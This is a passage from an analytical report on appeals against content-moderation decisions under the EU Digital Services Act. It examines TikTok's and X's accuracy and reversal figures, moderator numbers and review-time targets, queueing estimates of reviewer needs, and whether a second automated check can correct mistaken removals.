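In its first DSA report, for September 2023, TikTok (2023) defined accuracy as the proportion of videos and ads "which are appealed by users and are not reinstated", and reported about 94 percent accuracy for automated moderation. The remaining 6 percent was probably the share of all automated removals that TikTok reversed, including removals nobody appealed. Under TikTok's literal definition, it would be the share of appeals that succeeded. But over the next three months, TikTok received 1,588,819 author appeals and restored 945,095 items, equal to 59 percent of the appeals, and a jump from 6 to 59 percent is unlikely.

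For those three months, TikTok defined accuracy more clearly, as the proportion of videos and ads "where the original enforcement decision was upheld or maintained". The figure rose to 98.6 percent. However, TikTok had begun to count restrictions, such as limiting a video to adults, as well as removals. It restricted content 60.7 million times that quarter, nearly five times as often as it removed content. If users seldom contest restrictions, including them would raise the accuracy figure without the software improving.

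Suppose software removes 1,000 videos, 40 users appeal, and 20 get their videos back. TikTok would report 98 percent accuracy because 980 removals stood, even though half of the appeals succeeded.

This measure goes up when TikTok rejects more appeals or when fewer users file them. A platform that accepted no appeals could report almost perfect accuracy. The measure also leaves out harmful posts that the software missed, because it covers only decisions to act. Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. TikTok reported an error rate of 2.8 percent in Greece and 0.4 percent in Slovakia, but perhaps Greek users were more willing to appeal.

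### Reconciling accuracy with successful appeals

TikTok's claim of 99.2 percent accuracy is for the first half of 2025, while the 46 percent success rate is for the second half. TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in the second half were accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026), so the error rate tripled from 0.8 to 2.4 percent.

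Comments may explain much of the increase in the error rate. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok's latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* reports that TikTok removed 21.2 million items in the EU in the second half of 2024. It removed 27.8 million in the first half of 2025, and the total jumped to 112 million when TikTok included comments for the first time. If TikTok removed as much other content as before and made mistakes on it at the same rate, an error rate of 2.9 percent for comments would produce the overall 2.4 percent. This is plausible because short comments can be hard to judge without the conversation around them, but the software may also have become less accurate on videos.

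The lower accuracy figure doesn't fully resolve the conflict. Maynard's numbers imply that TikTok reversed about 7.1 million of its 112 million removals in the second half of 2025, or 6.4 percent. Software made 93.8 percent of the removals, or about 105 million. If 2.4 percent of those were wrong, they would account for 2.5 million reversals, leaving 4.6 million. Moderators' removals can't plausibly explain the rest, because TikTok would have had to reverse two-thirds of them.

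More likely, many of the appeals were about other penalties or came from people who had reported content. In 2023 TikTok counted appeals from authors only if they were about videos, ads or access to livestreaming, but its 2025 total probably covers more kinds of appeal.

Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative, more than twice the number of removals. The 7.1 million reversals equal 2.7 percent of those actions, close to TikTok's error rate of 2.4 percent. The two rates were also close at the end of 2023, when TikTok took about 74 million actions against content, restored 945,095 items, or 1.3 percent, and reported an error rate of 1.4 percent.

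The figures are therefore roughly consistent. Users appealed about 6 percent of TikTok's actions and won nearly half of those appeals, so TikTok reversed just under 3 percent of its actions. The comparison is approximate because TikTok's accuracy figure covers automated decisions, while the appeals also cover decisions by moderators. A proper check would require TikTok to publish how many automated decisions users appealed and how many of those appeals succeeded.

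Including comments also makes reversals look rarer if people seldom appeal the removal of a comment. If TikTok removed only 27.8 million items other than comments, and none of the appeals were about comments, the 7.1 million reversals would equal about a quarter of the non-comment removals.

Even if the figures are consistent, they leave out mistakes that nobody appealed. If 2 percent of the roughly 244 million actions without an appeal were wrong, TikTok left almost 5 million mistakes uncorrected.

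### Fewer moderators

TikTok has cut its moderation workforce while automating more of the work. It reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its update for the first half of 2026, a fall of 41 percent.

TikTok defends automation partly by citing its benefits for moderators. It says in the California filing that moderators removed 60 percent fewer shocking and graphic videos during 2024 because software handled more of them. Moderators can then concentrate on misinformation, hate speech and other material that depends on context. Appeals could also benefit if TikTok moved moderators from first decisions to appeals, but not if it cut their jobs.

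EU law does not stop a platform from reducing its staff. In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, Virkkunen responded to a question about changes at TikTok. She said that the DSA sets no specific rules on resources for moderation, but that qualified staff should ensure fair and unbiased decisions on complaints. TikTok could therefore lawfully automate nearly all its removals, as long as it kept enough qualified people for appeals.

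No published figure isolates the effect of the cuts on appeals. Globally, TikTok restored 4.8 percent of removed videos both before and after the automated share rose from 87 to 97 percent. This weakly suggests that the extra automation did not cause many more obvious mistakes, which would probably have led to more restorations. But reviewers with less time might have rejected more valid appeals, which would hide an increase in mistakes.

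Automation also makes the quality of appeals more important. TikTok uses moderators' decisions to improve its software, but moderators now make far fewer of the original removals, so appeals are one of the main remaining ways TikTok can learn that its software removed something by mistake. If software also decides the appeals, TikTok could train its systems on their own errors.

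## Twitter and X: appeals before and after the 2022 acquisition

In 2024 X, formerly Twitter, answered a typical appeal against a suspension in well under an hour, while some appeals over individual posts took two weeks. X did not disclose in its reports for that year how many of these appeals a person decided. It is also unclear whether appeals got better or worse after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, because Twitter had published so little about them.

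### Twitter's appeals before Musk

When Twitter decided that a post broke its rules, it usually stopped the author from posting until they deleted the post or appealed. Deleting was often quicker, so some people with good grounds for appeal probably deleted their posts instead. Suspended users could also appeal.

In 2019 Twitter said that a new way to appeal inside its app had made its responses 60 percent faster. It did not say how long responses took, so we can't compare this with X's later figures.

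Meyer and Pershan considered the four platforms' reporting on appeals incomplete in 2022. They quoted YouTube's figures for appeals and reinstated videos but gave none for Twitter. They also found no body that Twitter users could turn to after a failed appeal, whereas Meta's users had the Oversight Board.

### Staff cuts and an amnesty

The best official figures on the staff cuts come from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which required X to answer questions about online hate and published the results in January 2024. By May 2023, X had cut its trust and safety staff by 30 percent worldwide. It had cut the number of trust and safety engineers by 80 percent and the number of moderators it employed directly by 52 percent. Most of its moderators were contractors, and their number fell much less.

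The median response to a user's report became 20 percent slower for posts and 75 percent slower for direct messages. The regulator did not publish equivalent figures for appeals. X has since said that the same teams handle both reports and complaints, so appeals may have slowed too. But X could also have protected appeals from the cuts or automated them.

In November 2022, Musk asked Twitter users in a poll whether to offer suspended accounts a general amnesty. Most voted yes, and he announced that it would begin the following week. X later told the Australian regulator that it had reinstated 6,103 accounts, apparently counting only Australian ones. It had suspended 194 of them for hateful conduct.

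Twitter restored accounts under the amnesty without deciding whether each suspension had been right, so these reinstatements were not successful appeals. Users who had broken the rules got their accounts back along with users whom Twitter had wrongly suspended.

In February 2023, Twitter said it would now suspend accounts only for severe or repeated violations, and that anyone could appeal an existing suspension under the new criteria. Some of the appeals that succeeded that year therefore overturned decisions that were correct under the old rule.

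X's *TERREG Report 2023*, published under the EU's regulation on terrorist content, contains one of the few appeal figures from that year. X granted 2,954 appeals against enforcement of its policy on violent and hateful entities. This figure counts only successful appeals, so it doesn't show whether users usually won.

X published its first global transparency report in September 2024, a little over two years after Twitter's last one. X suspended 5.3 million accounts in the first half of 2024, according to Digiday. But it reported more than twice as many suspensions in the EU alone for late October 2023 to March 2024, nearly all of them for spam. The global figure must leave out most spam suspensions, so the two figures can't be combined into one series.

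### Appeals in X's EU reports

Since August 2023, the DSA has required X to report regularly on its moderation in the EU. X's *DSA Transparency Report 2023* (2023) covers less than eight weeks, from 28 August to 20 October. The next two reports together cover almost a year. The table combines figures from X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024) with totals calculated from the country figures X published for April to September 2024.

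| Subject of the appeal | Appeals, 21 Oct 2023–31 Mar 2024 | Reversed | Appeals, Apr–Sep 2024 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended accounts | 285,785 | 12% | 236,825 | 25% |
| Actions on content | 39,858 | 9% | 30,884 | 9% |
| Posts with restricted reach | 11,650 | 55% | 16,521 | 46% |
| Sensitive media | 5,212 | 53% | 2,475 | 72% |
| Live features | 1,147 | 0% | 1,797 | 0.1% |
| All appeals under X's rules | 343,652 | 14% | 288,502 | 25% |

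The second period is 20 days longer, so the fall in appeals is larger than it looks. X received about 1,750 suspension appeals a day in the first period and 1,290 in the second.

By contrast, the number of EU accounts that X's software suspended for spam rose from 10.8 million in the first period to about 80 million in the second. As on Facebook, hardly any of the owners appealed, probably because most of the accounts were fake.

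X restored about 59,000 accounts in the second period, up from 35,000 in the first. X (2025) says it has taken additional measures against spam accounts since 2024. These measures could have caught more real people by mistake, which would explain why more appeals succeeded. X might also have become more lenient.

The same report also breaks down suspensions by language and rule, and those figures cast doubt on the 25 percent. The reversal rate for automated spam suspensions was no higher than 16.4 percent in any language. Suspensions for misleading identities had higher reversal rates in some languages, but there were too few of them to raise the total to 25 percent. The two tables must count appeals differently, though X does not explain how.

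Repeat appeals may make the success rate look lower than the share of users who eventually win. For intellectual property suspensions in one language, X reported about 13 appeals for every suspension. Some of those appeals may have concerned older suspensions, but some users probably appealed repeatedly. If a user appeals four times and wins only on the last attempt, the success rate is 25 percent when counted by appeal and 100 percent when counted by user.

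The figures for content that X restricted as illegal are even less reliable. In the first period, X received 667 complaints and reversed 190 decisions, or 28 percent. In the second, it reported one complaint and nine reversals in Croatia, and two complaints and nine reversals in Finland. Appeals left over from the previous period could explain a few of these reversals, but Hungary and Luxembourg also had more reversals than complaints, which suggests that X made an error in the table.

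X has published four more EU reports since then, the latest in August 2026, according to the European Commission. The two from 2026 use the EU's common template, whose categories differ from those X used in 2024, so anyone comparing the two years would first have to match up the categories. The 2024 figures may not describe X's appeals today.

### Appeals against automated decisions

X calculates its overturn rate as the share of appeals that succeed, unlike TikTok, which treats every action that is not overturned as accurate. From late October 2023 to March 2024, users appealed 1.5 percent of automated actions and won 17 percent of those appeals. They appealed 7.2 percent of actions taken by people and won 9 percent of those appeals.

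As on Facebook, appeals against decisions made by software succeeded more often. Few owners of spam accounts appeal, so a high share of those who did appeal may have been genuine users.

Appeals succeeded especially often when X had restricted the reach of a post. X labels posts that may break its rules on subjects such as hateful conduct and shows them to fewer people. Software applied 87 percent of these labels in the first period, and more than half of the appeals against them succeeded. X describes the labelled posts as only "potentially" violating its rules, so it may apply labels more freely than it removes posts and expect more mistakes.

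From April to September 2024, X suspended 159,011 EU accounts for child sexual exploitation, nearly all by automated means. In most languages, it received between 26 and 78 appeals for every 100 automated suspensions, and in nearly every language it reversed fewer than 1 percent of these decisions. When people had made the original decision, X reversed more, typically between 2 and 7 percent.

The software may simply be very accurate here. X compares uploads with fingerprints of known abuse images supplied by child protection groups, police and other platforms, so a match is strong evidence. Offenders also have a reason to appeal, since they lose their accounts. But reviewers who trusted the match without checking the image would produce the same low rate, even if some fingerprints were included by mistake.

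Mistakes in this category can have consequences beyond the loss of an account. When X's automated systems remove such material, the company immediately reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that passes reports to police around the world. Restoring the account would not by itself withdraw the report.

### Six minutes or two weeks

In the first period, X took a median of 0.34 hours (about 20 minutes) to decide appeals under its own rules. For April to September 2024, it reported separate medians for each country and type of appeal.

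X's median time to decide a suspension appeal was under one hour in every EU country except Lithuania. In Germany, X received 55,216 suspension appeals and granted 30 percent of them, yet the median was 0.1 hours, or about six minutes. Appeals over content could take far longer.

| Country | Appeals over content, Apr–Sep 2024 | Median wait | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 978 | 0.6 hours | 11% |
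| Spain | 4,891 | 1.3 hours | 13% |
| France | 6,772 | 4.6 hours | 12% |
| Germany | 7,006 | 187 hours | 6% |
| Netherlands | 2,661 | 345 hours | 6% |
| Italy | 1,618 | 349 hours | 7% |
| Finland | 454 | 358 hours | 3% |

The longest median waits were in Finland, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Slovakia, all between 341 and 358 hours, or slightly more than 14 days. Six separate backlogs are unlikely to have produced such similar waits by chance.

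One possible explanation is that X automatically closes appeals that nobody has dealt with after two weeks. This would also fit the lower success rate in those six countries, where X reversed 5.7 percent of appealed decisions, compared with 9.6 percent in the rest of the EU. However, X does not mention such a time limit, and staff might instead have cleared old cases every two weeks.

The short waits for decisions on suspension appeals also suggest automation. X received almost eight times as many of these as appeals over content, yet answered them much faster. If the same reviewers handled both, X must have given suspensions extremely high priority. It seems more likely that software settled many of them. For example, it could restore an account suspended for spam once the owner passed a test showing that they were human.

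Such a test would help a real person mistaken for a bot, and it could explain why so many quick appeals succeeded. It wouldn't help someone suspended over the meaning of a post. Under a strict reading of Article 20 of the DSA, X would need to involve a person in each decision even if the test worked well.

### Moderators and the languages they speak

X's workforce shrank further across its first three EU reports. The Daily Dot gives the figures from the first report, and the later figures come from X's reports for 2024.

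| Moderators, by primary language | Autumn 2023 | Spring 2024 | Autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 90% of the total | 1,535 | 1,117 |
| German | 81 | 59 | 69 |
| French | 52 | 52 | 67 |
| Spanish | 20 | 29 | 15 |
| Italian | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All languages | 2,294 | 1,726 | 1,275 |

The total number of moderators fell by 44 percent in about a year. The Daily Dot describes the 2,294 people as moderators for the EU, but X said in both 2024 reports that its moderators work on cases from around the world, so the number available for European appeals at any one time must have been much smaller. By autumn 2024, a third of the moderators had been in their role for less than a year.

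X counts some moderators again under a second language. In autumn 2024, this added 71 German speakers, 74 French speakers and 41 Spanish speakers. Dutch was missing from both the main list and the second-language list, and X had reported no Dutch-speaking moderators in the spring either.

X received 33,677 suspension appeals from the Netherlands, though it may not have decided all of them, and reversed 27 percent of the decisions. Reviewing these appeals doesn't require much Dutch if most of the accounts were suspended for spam, because a reviewer can look at how an account behaves. Appeals over content are harder, because a reviewer using machine translation might miss an insult in a Dutch joke or find one that isn't there. Some of the appeals may not involve Dutch at all, since X counts them by country and some people in the Netherlands post in English.

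A lack of language skills doesn't explain all the delays. X had far more German speakers than Spanish speakers, but its median wait for content appeals was over a week in Germany and little more than an hour in Spain.

### Who or what decides

X describes in detail how people review one kind of complaint, those about decisions on illegal content. A reviewer checks the content against X's rules and then against the law. The reviewer can ask for a second or third opinion, and difficult cases can go to specialists or the company's lawyers. These complaints took a median of 2.8 hours in the period to March 2024, eight times as long as appeals under X's rules.

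These complaints made up 0.2 percent of the total in that period. For the other 99.8 percent, X says that its moderators work on complaints as well as initial reports, but it does not say how many complaints they decide, so people may review all of them or only a small share.

X's appeal form had an open text field where users could explain themselves. X said these explanations varied too much for it to report the grounds of appeal by category. The form does not show whether anyone read the explanations before X decided an appeal.

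X's moderators have since begun answering a fixed series of questions that leads to a decision, instead of judging immediately whether a post breaks a rule. X (2025) says this reduces bias and makes decisions more consistent. The questions could help on appeal if the first reviewer skipped something important. But if they leave out an exception, such as quoting an insult in order to condemn it, a second reviewer who answers them correctly will repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

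Neither of the 2024 reports mentions Grok, the AI model built into X, in connection with appeals. They describe language and image models that detect possible violations, along with simpler rules based on keywords and patterns of behaviour. The later report's coverage ends in September 2024, so the reports can't show whether X has since begun using Grok to decide appeals.

### The Mekić judgments

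A user can't appeal a restriction without knowing about it. In October 2023, X restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, after he shared an article about EU plans to scan private messages for child abuse material. X did not tell him. He found out when other people said they could no longer see his replies or find his account in search suggestions. When he contacted X, he got automated replies.

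In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in Mekić's favour in two cases he had brought. In one, it found that X had broken its contract with him as a paying subscriber. It also found that X had breached two duties under the DSA by not properly explaining the restriction and not giving him an effective way to contact the company. The DSA requires that a platform's contact point for users not rely solely on automated tools.

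The other case was about data protection. The court treated the restriction as an automated decision that significantly affected Mekić, who used the account professionally, and held that X owed him meaningful information about how the decision was made. The Court of Justice had interpreted the same GDPR rule on automated decisions in *SCHUFA*.

The judgments help users who get only standard replies, but they don't settle what Article 20 of the DSA requires. The court based its DSA ruling on the duties to explain decisions and provide a point of contact, not on Article 20's duty to involve people in appeals. A platform could meet the first two duties and still let software reject the appeal.

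The case also shows a limit of X's figures. X restricted Mekić's whole account without telling him. If other users never discover such restrictions, they will not appeal, and X's reports will understate how many would have disputed its decisions.

### Users who report content

In November 2025 the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened a formal investigation into X's complaint system. It is examining whether the system is easy to find and use, whether people who report content can appeal when X leaves it up, and whether X tells them the outcome and that they have a right to appeal. If X has broken the DSA, the regulator can fine it up to 6 percent of its annual turnover.

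X's own figures suggest that people rarely appealed when it rejected their reports of illegal content. Between late October 2023 and March 2024, X found no violation in about 131,000 such reports. Even if all 667 complaints about illegal content in that period came from the people who made those reports, only about one rejected report in 200 led to an appeal. Such appeals are much more common on Facebook.

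In 2022 Twitter offered no appeal to people who reported content, and contacted them only if it had acted on the report. If X's system still worked much like that in 2024, many people who reported content would not have known that the DSA had given them a right of appeal. They may also have been less interested in appealing, or thought it pointless.

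## Reviewer numbers, queue order and time per case

TikTok would have needed about 340 full-time reviewers to have a person decide every EU appeal it received in the second half of 2025 if each case took one minute, or about 1,700 if each took five. It had 3,674 moderators for the EU. Human review of every appeal therefore looks feasible for a company of that size, but it would take reviewers away from other work, and a platform could run short of reviewers in some languages even if it had enough in total.

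### How long a review takes

There seem to be no public figures for how long reviewers spend on each appeal. The available figures are for first reviews, and most are targets that managers set, so the real times may differ.

Gebrekidan interviewed eleven TikTok workers in London for *Unveiling* (2026), a report that their trade union supported. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) describes the same work in Colombia. WVTF's *Former TikTok moderators sue over emotional toll of 'extremely disturbing' videos* (2022) reports the claims of two American moderators who sued the company. Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content* summarises workers' accounts of moderating for Meta in Nairobi. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) draws on interviews with moderators in India.

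| Moderators | Target | Time per item | Accuracy target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, London | 172 videos an hour | 21 seconds | above 90% | Gebrekidan |
| TikTok, Colombia | 900 videos a day | about 15 seconds | no figure | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| TikTok, United States (alleged) | a time limit per video | up to 25 seconds | above 80% | WVTF |
| Meta, Nairobi | a time limit per item | up to 50 seconds | no figure | Zeale |
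| Unnamed platforms, India | about 1,500 items in eight hours | 15–20 seconds | no figure | University of Queensland |

The Colombian moderator worked seven hours a day, excluding breaks. At 15 seconds each, 900 videos would take less than four hours, so he may have had closer to 28 seconds per video on average. A later version of the American lawsuit, the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Second Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2022), also mentions 15 seconds, but it cites the Colombian article, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

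In London, moderators had to watch each video to the end, usually at double speed. Their accuracy target was 90 percent, which allowed up to 100 mistakes in 1,000 videos. Anyone who missed it three times in a row could be put on a performance plan and could lose their job as a result.

Review times also vary widely around the average. Facebook staff wrote in 2021 that a review could take from a few seconds to many minutes. One London moderator said she had to watch entire livestreams, even if they lasted several hours.

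Appeals could take longer than first reviews, because the reviewer may have to read an explanation or look through an account's history. They could be quicker if the reviewer goes straight to the disputed moment, as YouTube says its reviewers do. In 2021 Meta did not tell reviewers that a case was an appeal, so they probably spent about as long on appeals as on anything else. If the 50-second limit in Nairobi was typical of Meta, reviewers spent less than a minute on each appeal that reached them.

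### How many reviewers appeals would need

The number of reviewers a platform needs is

reviewers = appeals × handling time ÷ productive hours per reviewer.

TikTok received 15.4 million EU appeals in the second half of 2025. Reviewing each one for a minute would take about 257,000 hours. If a reviewer spends six hours a day on cases for 125 days in half a year, or 750 hours, the appeals would require about 342 reviewers.

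| Time per appeal | Hours of work | Reviewers needed | As share of TikTok's EU moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 86,000 | 114 | 3% |
| 1 minute | 257,000 | 342 | 9% |
| 5 minutes | 1,283,000 | 1,711 | 47% |
| 15 minutes | 3,850,000 | 5,133 | 140% |

Six productive hours a day is realistic. The Intercept (2020) reported that Facebook's contractors told some moderators to review for 48 minutes a day more than their previous quota of 5.5 hours. But 125 working days leaves little room for holidays and illness. With 115 days of 5.5 hours, the five-minute review would need about 2,000 people.

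Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators in the first half of 2026, 64 more than in the previous half-year, which gives the earlier figure of 3,674. Meta received almost as many appeals on Facebook and Instagram, 15.3 million, and had about 7,700 EU moderators in March 2026. At five minutes per appeal, the work would have occupied 22 percent of those moderators. After the cut to about 5,900 that Social Media Today reports, it would occupy 29 percent.

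Both companies also have moderators who aren't counted in these EU totals. In 2024 Meta had about 15,000 worldwide, and TikTok said more than 40,000 people worked on moderation, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is content moderation?* (2024). Many of them probably don't know the languages needed for European appeals.

Griffin and Stallman, writing on Verfassungsblog, quote Evelyn Douek's view that appeals would overload "anything but an impractically large workforce". For TikTok, her view would hold if each appeal took 15 minutes, but it is hard to defend at one minute. At five minutes, it depends on how much the company is willing to pay. At the London moderators' top salary of £25,000, 1,711 reviewers would cost about £43 million a year, or £1.39 per appeal. Managers, offices and psychological support would cost extra, but TikTok's owner, ByteDance, earned about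 $34 billion from advertising in 2020, according to the American lawsuit.

Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, objects more persuasively that the money might do more good elsewhere. She points out that spammers and trolls file huge numbers of groundless appeals, and that people who appeal tend to come from more privileged groups, such as men. Checking random samples of removals might therefore produce fairer results. Moderators working at the London pace could check about 220 million videos in the time it would take to spend five minutes on each of TikTok's appeals.

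Keller also worries about smaller platforms. They receive fewer appeals, so the formula gives them fewer reviewers, but they still have to build an appeals system and find people who speak the necessary languages.

### What the calculation leaves out

The total number of reviewers is a poor guide to whether each language has enough. Meta listed 7,932 reviewers of EU languages for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. About two-thirds covered Spanish or Portuguese, although Spain and Portugal have only 13 percent of Facebook's EU users. Meta's teams for these languages review material from around the world, so they presumably spend much of their time on content from Latin America.

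Poland has about 9 percent of Facebook's EU users. If it also accounted for 9 percent of Meta's 15.3 million appeals, reviewing each one for five minutes would take 158 people, but Meta had only 135 Polish-language reviewers to handle appeals and all their other work. At one minute each, it would take 32.

Meta had three reviewers each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. With only one Maltese reviewer, it could not offer a second opinion from another person who understood the post. Meta also has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material such as nudity, which they can usually judge on appeal without knowing the language.

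The formula also assumes a steady flow of appeals. Meta says that a news event or spam attack can increase removals and then cause a surge in appeals. If a platform has 10 percent more reviewers than it needs on average and appeals double for a week, the backlog would then take about nine weeks to clear.

Appeals over accounts can take much longer than appeals over posts. Handling time depends partly on how far back a reviewer looks in the user's history, according to TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*. If Meta spent 15 minutes on each of the 3.8 million appeals against Facebook account terminations in the first half of 2025, it would need about 1,270 reviewers, or 16 percent of those it listed. Other appeals need specialists, such as the reviewers Meta trains to assess defamation.

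Some appeals need more than one reviewer. TikTok reversed 46 percent of the decisions that users appealed. At five minutes per review, it would need about 2,500 reviewers instead of 1,700 if a second person had to confirm each reversal and spent as long on it as the first.

Reviewers also have to check new posts and reports. A company that moved half its moderators to appeals would have to leave more first decisions to software, which could produce more mistakes and therefore more appeals.

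Other omissions make the estimate too high. A platform can dismiss duplicate appeals without a full review, and correcting one bad entry in a matching bank can settle hundreds of appeals at once.

### Why waits grow so quickly

A report published by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, attributes delays before human review to limited resources and large volumes of content. But a queue can grow long even when a platform has enough reviewers on average.

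Appeals arrive at irregular intervals, and some take longer to review than others. A reviewer who has nothing to do for ten minutes can't use that time on appeals that haven't arrived yet. After a rush, a reviewer with plenty of spare time soon catches up, but one who is almost always busy still has a backlog when the next rush begins.

Take one reviewer who needs an average of five minutes per appeal and can therefore decide 12 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and widely varying handling times, the average wait before the review starts is

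wait = handling time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*),

where *u* is utilisation, the share of time that the reviewer is busy.

| Appeals per hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9.6 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 minutes |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 minutes |
| 11.88 | 99% | over 8 hours |

Raising reviewer utilisation from 95 to 99 percent lets reviewers decide 4 percent more appeals but makes users wait five times as long. If more than 12 appeals keep arriving every hour, the queue never stops growing.

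Facebook found the same effect when it simulated its own review system. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a proposal to give reviewers in Texas an additional queue. This would have increased their workload by only 3 percent, from 1,601 to 1,653 of the 1,660 hours available. In the simulation, utilisation rose from 96.4 to 99.6 percent, and the average time from a case's arrival to the decision rose from about 3 minutes to 22. The paper disguises some numbers to protect company information, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

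A platform with a reviewer at 95 percent utilisation has several ways to shorten the wait. The table applies them to the five-minute example.

| What the platform does | Average wait before review |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 minutes |
| Adds a second reviewer | 1.5 minutes |
| Cuts the average review from five minutes to four | 13 minutes |
| Keeps a fifth of the appeals away from the reviewer | 16 minutes |

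Hiring a second reviewer reduces the delay most but doubles the wage bill. Cutting a minute from each review removes most of the delay at no extra wage cost, which helps explain why managers set strict time targets. A platform can also send fewer appeals to reviewers by letting software decide them, making it harder to appeal, or closing appeals automatically, as Meta did during the pandemic. All these changes would shorten the published waiting time, but only hiring gives users a faster answer without reducing the attention some appeals get.

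Platforms can sometimes shorten reviews without making them worse. TSPA suggests highlighting keywords in long texts, marking the relevant moment in a video, and adding keyboard shortcuts, which save time that reviewers would otherwise spend searching or clicking.

Making people put more effort into an appeal can also save reviewers' time. *AppealMod* (Atreja, 2023) tested such a system in a four-month randomised experiment in a Reddit community of more than 29 million users, where volunteers handle appeals against bans. The system reduced the volunteers' workload and exposed them to less abuse, but they still made the decisions. A platform that tries this should check whether fewer appeals succeed.

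Large teams can stay busy without causing such long waits. In the same model, users wait less than four minutes when 20 reviewers share a queue at 95 percent utilisation, compared with 95 minutes when one reviewer works alone. Speakers of widely used languages can therefore get much faster answers than speakers of Maltese, even if every reviewer is equally busy.

The three-minute average in Facebook's simulation included the human review, so human reviewers could have made some of the rejections that Facebook, Instagram and YouTube users received within minutes.

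### Which appeals come first

In Meta's system for first reviews, software chooses a queue for each free reviewer that suits their language and other skills, according to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024). It then assigns the case with the highest "review value", which combines severity and expected views with how long the review will take. The reviewer can decide the case, put it back or send it to another queue.

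Since nobody can see a removed post, appeals need a different calculation. TSPA notes that platforms can estimate how many views a post would have had without the removal. A platform could combine that estimate with the chance that the removal was a mistake:

priority = chance of a mistake × harm per hour of delay ÷ handling time.

This adapts a standard result in queueing theory, the *cμ* rule, which gives priority to cases where delay does more harm and review takes less time. In an invented example, a shop's disabled account has a 20 percent chance of being a mistake, each hour of delay does 60 units of harm, and the review takes ten minutes. Its priority is 0.2 × 60 ÷ 10 = 1.2. A removed comment has a 50 percent chance of being a mistake, does one unit of harm per hour of delay and takes one minute to review, so its priority is 0.5.

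The account appeal should come first, even though the comment appeal is quicker to review and more likely to succeed. A platform that always took the quickest case would review the comment first. It might also report a shorter median wait, because many users with simple cases would get fast answers while a smaller number with complicated cases waited.

If the estimated chance of a mistake comes from the classifier that removed the post, errors it made with high confidence, like the one over the Al-Shifa video, will go to the back of the queue. New cases with higher priority may also keep moving ahead of an old one, so the platform needs a maximum waiting time. Reviewing some appeals in random order would show whether the estimates were missing appeals that should succeed.

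Researchers have tried to improve on the *cμ* rule for first reviews. Makhijani and colleagues explain that the rule fits moderation poorly because workloads change, a post's audience is hard to predict, and nobody knows how harmful a post is until someone reviews it. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) addresses unpredictable audiences. Meta has deployed a method that adjusts to new trends and combines the scores of several classifiers to decide what people should review.

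This work aims to get harmful posts reviewed before they spread. Reviewing those posts sooner would not necessarily help people whose posts Meta had wrongly removed. There seems to be no public measurement of how much faster successful appeals would be decided if the queue were ordered better. A platform could measure this by randomly assigning appeals to two differently ordered queues and comparing how long the successful ones took.

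Platforms can also give priority to particular users. Under Meta's cross-check programme, posts by some prominent users and business partners received extra human review before Meta could remove them. The Oversight Board criticised this in 2022 because harmful posts could stay up during the review and the programme seemed designed largely to serve Meta's business interests.

Extra care with prominent accounts is arguably reasonable, since wrongly removing a post with millions of readers affects more people. But cross-check gave those users a human check before a removal, whereas most other users had to appeal afterwards, with no guarantee that a person would look. Cross-check also left reviewers less time for those appeals. Paid support such as Meta Verified could create a similar inequality.

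## What a second automated check can correct

On appeal, a second automated check can correct the first one's mistake only if the platform gives the software new information, uses a different model, or requires more certainty to keep a post down than it did to remove it. Otherwise, the same model scores the same post against the same threshold, and the post stays down however good the user's case is.

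### When the second answer can differ

Asking the same model again rarely helps. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on posts containing slurs and asked some of them to explain each decision. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat each gave essentially identical explanations across three runs. A model with more randomness might change its answer, but not because of the merits of the appeal.

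A higher threshold on appeal can correct mistaken removals of posts with borderline scores. Suppose software removes posts that score at least 0.90 for hate speech but keeps them down on appeal only if they score at least 0.97. A harmless post that scored 0.93 is restored, but so is a hateful post with the same score. The higher threshold would not restore posts like the Al-Shifa video, which the software removed with high confidence.

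The user's explanation is the most obvious source of new information. A classifier built to score images cannot use it, but a language model can read it alongside the post. However, people who broke the rules can claim they were joking. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information sufficient to start a review from information sufficient to overturn a decision. A platform could apply the lower standard and send a post to a human reviewer when the user plausibly claims satire, without restoring it automatically.

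Account history can help too, since someone who has posted about cancer treatment for years is probably not posting pornography. But if the history includes earlier wrongful removals, the second check may count those against the user.

Sometimes the missing information is already in the post. Instagram's software once removed a picture showing symptoms of breast cancer because it detected nudity, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared across the top in Portuguese. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta improved the software's ability to use such text. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped ensure that 2,500 posts went to human reviewers instead of being removed, which a second check by the old software would not have done.

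A second model helps most when it works differently from the first. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reddit moderation bot that enforced a ban on transgender topics and removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren". Almost any language model would avoid that mistake, but if one language model misreads a joke, a second may well misread it too.

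### A thousand appeals

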